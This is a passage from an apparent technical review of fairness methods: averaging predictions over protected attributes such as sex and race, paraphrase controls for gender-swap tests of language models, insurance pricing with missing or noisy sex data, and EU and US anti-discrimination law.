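Averaging over gender would also keep the patient's age in the description, which matters medically. The blind condition removed age, and every model's agreement with the hospital's ratings fell, slightly for Gemini and sharply for Nemotron. But blinding could remove gender and keep age. Unlike a tabular model, a language model accepts a description with the gender left out, so the operator can delete it without retraining and needs only one query.

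EQUITRIAGE did not test averaging. Young and Matthews mention taking the most common rating across the two versions, but they report no results. This rule would also fail when the two ratings differ, which is when it is needed, because neither rating is more common than the other.

### The paraphrase control

If a model changes its answer when the patient's gender changes, any small edit might have changed that answer too. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compared to What?* with the model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, while rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. The difference, about seven questions, is not statistically significant.

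One recommended control is to compare every swap with a paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text. The first step is to measure the share of the text that the swap changes. A language model then rewords the original until it has changed nearly the same share. When this control was applied to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect. The method still detected a clear gender bias in a consistent direction in a test that asked models to infer people's occupations from short biographies.

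The same control is needed in any trial of swap-and-average. Averaging several answers smooths out random variation whether or not the versions differ in gender. Suppose a model's score for a person is

q + d·a + e

where q depends on the person's qualifications, d is the effect of being a man, and e is a random reaction to the wording with standard deviation σ. Let d = 0.02 and σ = 0.05, and compare the scores of a man and a woman with the same qualifications, using separate queries for each.

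| Method | Mean squared difference between the two people | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One query each | d² + 2σ² = 0.0054 | |
| Average of two paraphrases, real gender | d² + σ² = 0.0029 | 46% |
| Average of a male and a female version | σ² = 0.0025 | 54% |

Without the paraphrasing control, the whole 54% reduction would seem to come from gender swapping, although asking twice with a paraphrase achieves 46%. But swapping removes the consistent advantage for men, which remains at 0.02 with paraphrasing. A trial should therefore give both methods the same number of queries and report the direction of the remaining differences as well as their size. It should also include blinding, which might work as well with a single query.

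Some recent models may also have little direct dependence left to remove. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and changed only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. Black job applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction. In rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic difference they found, so an operator who asks for rankings should also average over the order of the candidates.

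This doesn't contradict the salary gaps that Keita and colleagues found. They used mostly older models, asked for a dollar figure, and changed titles, pronouns and descriptions as well as names. Vohra and Ravikiran caution that names are a weak signal and that their results don't certify any deployed system as fair.

### Removing identity first, or training the model to ignore it

For generated prose, an operator can rewrite the request and generate one answer, instead of combining answers to several versions of it. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a system that removes the personal details in a question that it classifies as irrelevant to the answer. This is a form of blinding with exceptions. The system would remove the user's sex from a question about algebra but keep it in one about pregnancy. Its rewritten questions agreed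 with human judgments of relevance 98.8% of the time.

Developers who control a model can also train it to give equally good answers to different groups. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) finds that standard methods such as reinforcement learning improve answers overall but widen the differences in quality between groups. The paper proposes a reward that compares how the model answers pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's identity. Training with this reward reduced the differences while preserving overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers when identity was relevant.

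A model trained this way needs only one query and can write ordinary prose, and its training can affect more than the final score or label. Training also reduced the gap further in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, to 1.0 compared with 11.1 for averaging. But training requires access to the model's parameters and doesn't guarantee that two matching requests will get the same answer. Blinding and averaging remain the practical options for an operator who rents a model and needs a score or a label. No experiment described here has compared the two on a current model with a paraphrase control.

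## What does use in a deployed system require, and whose decisions change?

An operator that rents a model can use averaging only if the model takes the protected attribute as an input. Otherwise every altered copy gets the same score as the original. The service must also use the value the operator enters, and Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that it may not. For example, a credit-scoring service might look up an applicant's sex in its own files and ignore the change. The operator can check by sending a sample of records once with each value of the attribute. If the scores never change, averaging will have no effect.

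The operator must also know which values the model accepts for each protected attribute and query it once for each combination. The last column of the table assumes two sexes, five racial categories, four age bands and two disability statuses.

| Attributes varied | Queries per person, two values each | Queries per person, more detailed categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 2 |
| Sex and race | 4 | 10 |
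| Sex, race and age | 8 | 40 |
| Sex, race, age and disability | 16 | 80 |

The extra queries take little time on small models. On the Adult data, Arévalo and Oliva found that averaging added 1 to 2 milliseconds per 100 predictions for logistic regression, and less than 10 for random forests and XGBoost. Chen and colleagues report an average of 6.52 seconds per task for FairHOME, compared with 11.48 to 565.20 seconds for the other methods they tested. They describe this as the time for "mutation", so it may not include the extra predictions. If a service charges per request, cost matters more than speed, and querying every combination of three binary attributes multiplies the bill by eight.

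### Why training still needs the attribute

The operator enters each possible value of sex for every applicant, so it doesn't need to ask applicants for theirs. The developer did need training records that included sex, because the model couldn't otherwise learn separate predictions for women and men. Lindholm and colleagues call this an "apparent paradox", because someone has to collect a protected attribute to stop a model from inferring it. The operator needs the attribute for at least a sample of people to check whether the gap in approvals has narrowed, but it can measure the flip rate without it.

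Lindholm and colleagues designed their multi-task network for insurers that know the sex of only some customers. An ordinary network takes x and sex as inputs, so the insurer can train it only on customers whose sex it knows. The multi-task network takes only x and produces four outputs:

- the customer's expected cost as a woman;
- the customer's expected cost as a man;
- the probability that the customer is a woman;
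- a blended cost, which weights the first two outputs by the probability of each sex.

If the insurer knows a customer's sex, training compares the predicted cost for that sex with the customer's actual claims, and the predicted probability of each sex with the recorded sex. Training also compares the blended cost with every customer's claims, so customers of unknown sex still contribute. For example, if the network predicts a cost of 200 for female smokers and 240 for male smokers, and predicts that 80% of smokers are men, the blended cost is 232. If smokers of unknown sex cost 250 on average, training raises both cost predictions, but mainly the one for men.

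Once the network is trained, the insurer ignores the predicted probability of each sex and averages the two costs with fixed weights. The network produces both costs at once, so averaging needs no extra queries.

Lindholm and colleagues tested the network on 100,000 simulated health insurance customers, with data on sex deleted for some of them. The table shows how far the averaged prices were from the true averaged prices, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence in thousandths, where lower is better.

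| Customers whose sex is missing | Ordinary network | Multi-task network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 70%, chosen at random | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 90% of smokers aged 45 or under, 70% of others | 0.93 | 0.38 |

The ordinary network was slightly better with complete data, but the multi-task network was better when the insurer knew the sex of fewer than half its customers. In the last row, most of the young smokers were women, so deleting their sex from the data also distorted the weights. Women made up 45% of all customers but 40.3% of those whose sex was still known. The multi-task network estimated women's share of all customers at 44.9%.

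In this test, the chance that a customer's sex was missing depended only on age and smoking, which the insurer knew. If women with high medical costs were less likely to state their sex, both networks would learn the wrong patterns from the remaining records.

### Training on deliberately noisy records

Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, consider an insurer that cannot access its customers' protected attributes. A trusted third party holds only a randomized version of them. Each record shows the true value with probability π and a false one otherwise, so nobody can be sure of a customer's sex, for example. The insurer sends the other features and the claims to the third party, which trains the model.

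The 75 non-smokers in the earlier insurance example are 45 women who cost 100 each and 30 men who cost 140 each. With π = 0.8, a fifth of each group appears under the wrong sex.

| Recorded as | Actual women | Actual men | Total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 36 | 6 | 4,440 | 105.7 |
| Man | 9 | 24 | 4,260 | 129.1 |

A model trained directly on these records would put the difference between men and women at about 23 instead of 40. Zhang and colleagues correct this by changing how much each record counts in training. For a binary attribute, a record counts π/(2π − 1) towards the group it shows and −(1 − π)/(2π − 1) towards the other group. These weights are 4/3 and −1/3 here, which gives

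women's total cost: 4/3 × 4,440 − 1/3 × 4,260 = 4,500

number of women: 4/3 × 42 − 1/3 × 33 = 45

The average is 100, the correct cost for women. The recovery is exact here because exactly a fifth of each group was recorded wrongly. In real data the share varies by chance, and the weights magnify the resulting errors. The weights grow as π approaches 0.5, where the records carry no information about sex. One term in the error bound of Zhang and colleagues is proportional to 1/(2π − 1) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of customers, so keeping it constant when π falls from 0.8 to 0.6 requires nine times as many customers.

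If the third party doesn't know π, it can estimate π from customers whose other features reveal the attribute with certainty, if there are any. For example, if 80% of customers with a degree from a women's college appear as women, π is about 0.8. Underestimating π is more harmful than overestimating it, because an estimate that is too low makes the weights too large.

### Who crosses the threshold?

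Averaging the two predictions with equal weights moves each score by half the difference between them. If entering "man" instead of "woman" adds 0.08 to every score and the threshold for a loan is 0.5, the only decisions that change are for women who scored between 0.46 and 0.50, who are now approved, and men who scored between 0.50 and 0.54, who are now refused.

The total number of approvals can change too. Suppose 3,000 women and 7,000 men apply, and each 0.01-wide range of scores near the threshold contains 1% of the women and 1% of the men.

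| Weights | Women's scores | Men's scores | Women who gain a loan | Men who lose a loan | Change in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | +0.040 | −0.040 | 120 | 280 | −160 |
| Population shares | +0.056 | −0.024 | 168 | 168 | 0 |

With equal weights, the lender makes 160 fewer loans because men lose loans and there are more men than women. Population weights keep the number of loans constant here, but only because the two groups are equally concentrated near the threshold.

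Whether the lender gains or loses money depends on whether the original scores were accurate. If they were, 47.2% of the 168 women and 51.2% of the 168 men would repay, so lending to the women instead of the men would result in about seven fewer repaid loans. If the scores were accurate for men but 0.08 too low for women, 55.2% of the women would repay, and the switch would result in about seven more repaid loans.

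With two attributes, some people's scores hardly move. If entering "man" adds 0.08 and entering "white" adds 0.06, averaging over all four combinations has these effects:

- non-white women gain 0.07;
- white women gain 0.01;
- non-white men lose 0.01;
- white men lose 0.07.

### Gains and losses under eight methods

Most fairness measures record only the gap between groups, so they can't show whether it narrowed because one group gained or the other lost. Earlier studies of image and text models found that fairness methods often narrowed gaps by making results worse for everyone, which researchers call levelling down. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also happens with tabular data.

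They used five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German, and the same four types of model as in the FairHOME experiments. This gave 32 tasks with one protected attribute and 12 with two. They ran each method 20 times on each task and counted the statistically significant changes in each group's approval rate. The table covers the 32 tasks with one attribute. The "advantaged" group is the one the original data favoured, and the other is "disadvantaged".

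| Method | Advantaged group: rate rose | Advantaged group: rate fell | Disadvantaged group: rate rose | Disadvantaged group: rate fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 4 | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Reweighting | 0 | 22 | 21 | 0 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 1 | 17 | 22 | 0 |
| FairSMOTE | 8 | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| LTDD, which removes biased parts of features | 2 | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| MAAT | 2 | 19 | 21 | 0 |
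| FairMask | 0 | 11 | 15 | 0 |
| MirrorFair | 2 | 15 | 28 | 2 |
| **Total, out of 256** | **19** | **133** | **164** | **8** |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods are zero-sum, helping the disadvantaged group at the other group's expense. This describes the general pattern reasonably well, but the gains and losses don't always cancel out. For example, MirrorFair raised the overall approval rate by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

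The study didn't include FairHOME or CAFP. Of the eight methods it did include, FairMask and MirrorFair work most like them. FairMask had the mildest effects, on average lowering the advantaged group's approval rate by 1.5 points and raising the disadvantaged group's by 1.4. MirrorFair most often helped the disadvantaged group, as expected, since it has extra rules that favour that group near the threshold.

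For tasks with two protected attributes, Chen and colleagues ranked the four subgroups by how often they had favourable outcomes in the training data. MirrorFair raised the approval rate of the lowest-ranked subgroup in all 12 tasks and lowered that of the highest-ranked one in seven. It raised the second-highest subgroup's rate in four tasks and lowered it in five. In the averaging example, the scores of white women and non-white men can likewise move slightly in either direction.

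In the study, larger fairness improvements also correlated with larger losses for the advantaged group. This correlation is partly arithmetic, because lowering the higher approval rate narrows the parity gap.

The disadvantaged group's false-positive rate rose in 156 of the 256 cases. Chen and colleagues regard this as a benefit because more people receive the favourable outcome. But in lending, it means more loans to people who will default, which can leave them in debt and damage their credit records.

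### Correcting only one group

Chen and colleagues also tried applying MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group and keeping the original decisions for everyone else. The advantaged group's approval rate was higher than under the usual version in 19 of the 32 tasks and lower in one. The parity gap was wider than under the usual version in 16 tasks and narrower in one. Chen and colleagues call the result a Pareto improvement, meaning some people gain and nobody loses.

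That is possible only if the operator can increase the number of favourable decisions. This version raised the overall approval rate by 3.3 percentage points on average, so a lender would have to fund 33 more loans per 1,000 applicants. A lender with a fixed budget would have to refuse other applicants instead.

Correcting only one group's scores also means treating the groups differently. Suppose a lender averages each woman's score with the score she would get as a man, but leaves men's scores unchanged. A woman who scored 0.45 now gets 0.49, while a man whose other inputs are the same keeps his 0.53. The lender still refuses her and approves him because of their sex, and half of the score's direct dependence on sex remains.

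### Does the law count a neutralized attribute as used?

The method's legality may depend on whether a law forbids using a protected attribute or treating people differently because of it. Averaging the predictions could satisfy a ban on different treatment but violate a ban on using the attribute.

The main text for insurance in the European Union is Directive 2004/113/EC. Under Article 5(1), using sex to calculate premiums and benefits must not make them differ between individuals. This is narrower than the ban on using gender as a rating factor that Zhang and colleagues describe. The directive originally let member states make exceptions based on actuarial data, but the EU's Court of Justice struck these down in its 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment.

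Averaging fits this wording well, because a man and a woman with the same x pay the same premium. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment also allow insurers to keep collecting and using data on sex for internal purposes such as calculating reserves. But the directive doesn't mention models that learn from sex and then average over it. The directive also prohibits indirect discrimination, so an insurer may still have to justify a feature that raises premiums mainly for one sex.

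US lending law is stricter about the use of protected attributes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements it, generally forbids lenders from considering these characteristics in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. Arévalo and Oliva give the example of a financial company that rents a credit model with gender or age among its inputs, and write that averaging "enables compliance" with fairness regulations. They don't explain how averaging would satisfy Regulation B, and a US lender may not be allowed to use a model with gender as an input at all.

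A lender could argue that it runs the model on every applicant as both a man and a woman, so no one's own sex affects the decision. An applicant could reply that the model was trained with sex as an input and that its predictions for each sex still determine the score. A man whose score fell from 0.52 to 0.48 might add that he would have gotten the loan without the correction for sex.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. Averaging the predictions applies the same formula to everyone, which makes it easier to defend than a correction for one group. But its purpose is still to change scores that depend on race or sex, so the rule may still apply.

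The constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which binds government bodies such as courts, raises the same issue. Yang and Dobbie challenge the mainstream view that using a protected characteristic in an algorithm always violates equal protection. They argue for using race when estimating a model to remove the direct and proxy effects of race from the predictions. Their argument supports averaging, but it is a scholarly proposal, and a court could reject it.

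### When the attribute is relevant

Averaging is appropriate only if the decision shouldn't depend on the attribute, and in medicine it often should. The World Health Organization defines anaemia as a haemoglobin level below 130 grams per litre in men and below 120 in women who are not pregnant. A model that has learned this rule gives a man with a level of 125 a score of 1 and a woman with the same level a score of 0, but averaging the scores for the male and female versions of each patient gives both 0.5. A vote between the two versions would tie, and FairHOME's tie rule would give both patients the same diagnosis, which must be wrong for one of them.

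A hospital can leave sex out of the list of attributes to vary and average over race alone:

f̂(x, sex) = Σ f(x, sex, race) P(race)

where the sum runs over all racial categories. The hospital then has to enter the patient's real sex, and the flip rate is zero for race but not for sex.

Accuracy alone can't determine which attributes belong on the list. EU law forbids insurers to charge men and women different premiums because of their sex, even if sex predicts insurance costs very well. Lindholm and colleagues treat the division between protected and permitted features as set by law or social norms before modelling starts. The list can also vary by use. Regulation B allows a statistically sound credit-scoring system to use age, provided that age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over.

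A protected attribute can be related both to the true outcome and to errors in how it was recorded. Suppose heart attacks are less common in women of a certain age than in men of the same age, but doctors have also missed some of the women's heart attacks. A model trained on the recorded diagnoses will predict a lower risk for these women, partly because their risk is lower and partly because of the missed diagnoses. Averaging the predictions for both sexes would remove both parts of the difference, while entering only the patient's real sex would keep both. To separate them, the hospital needs better labels, for example from a study that gave every patient the same tests.
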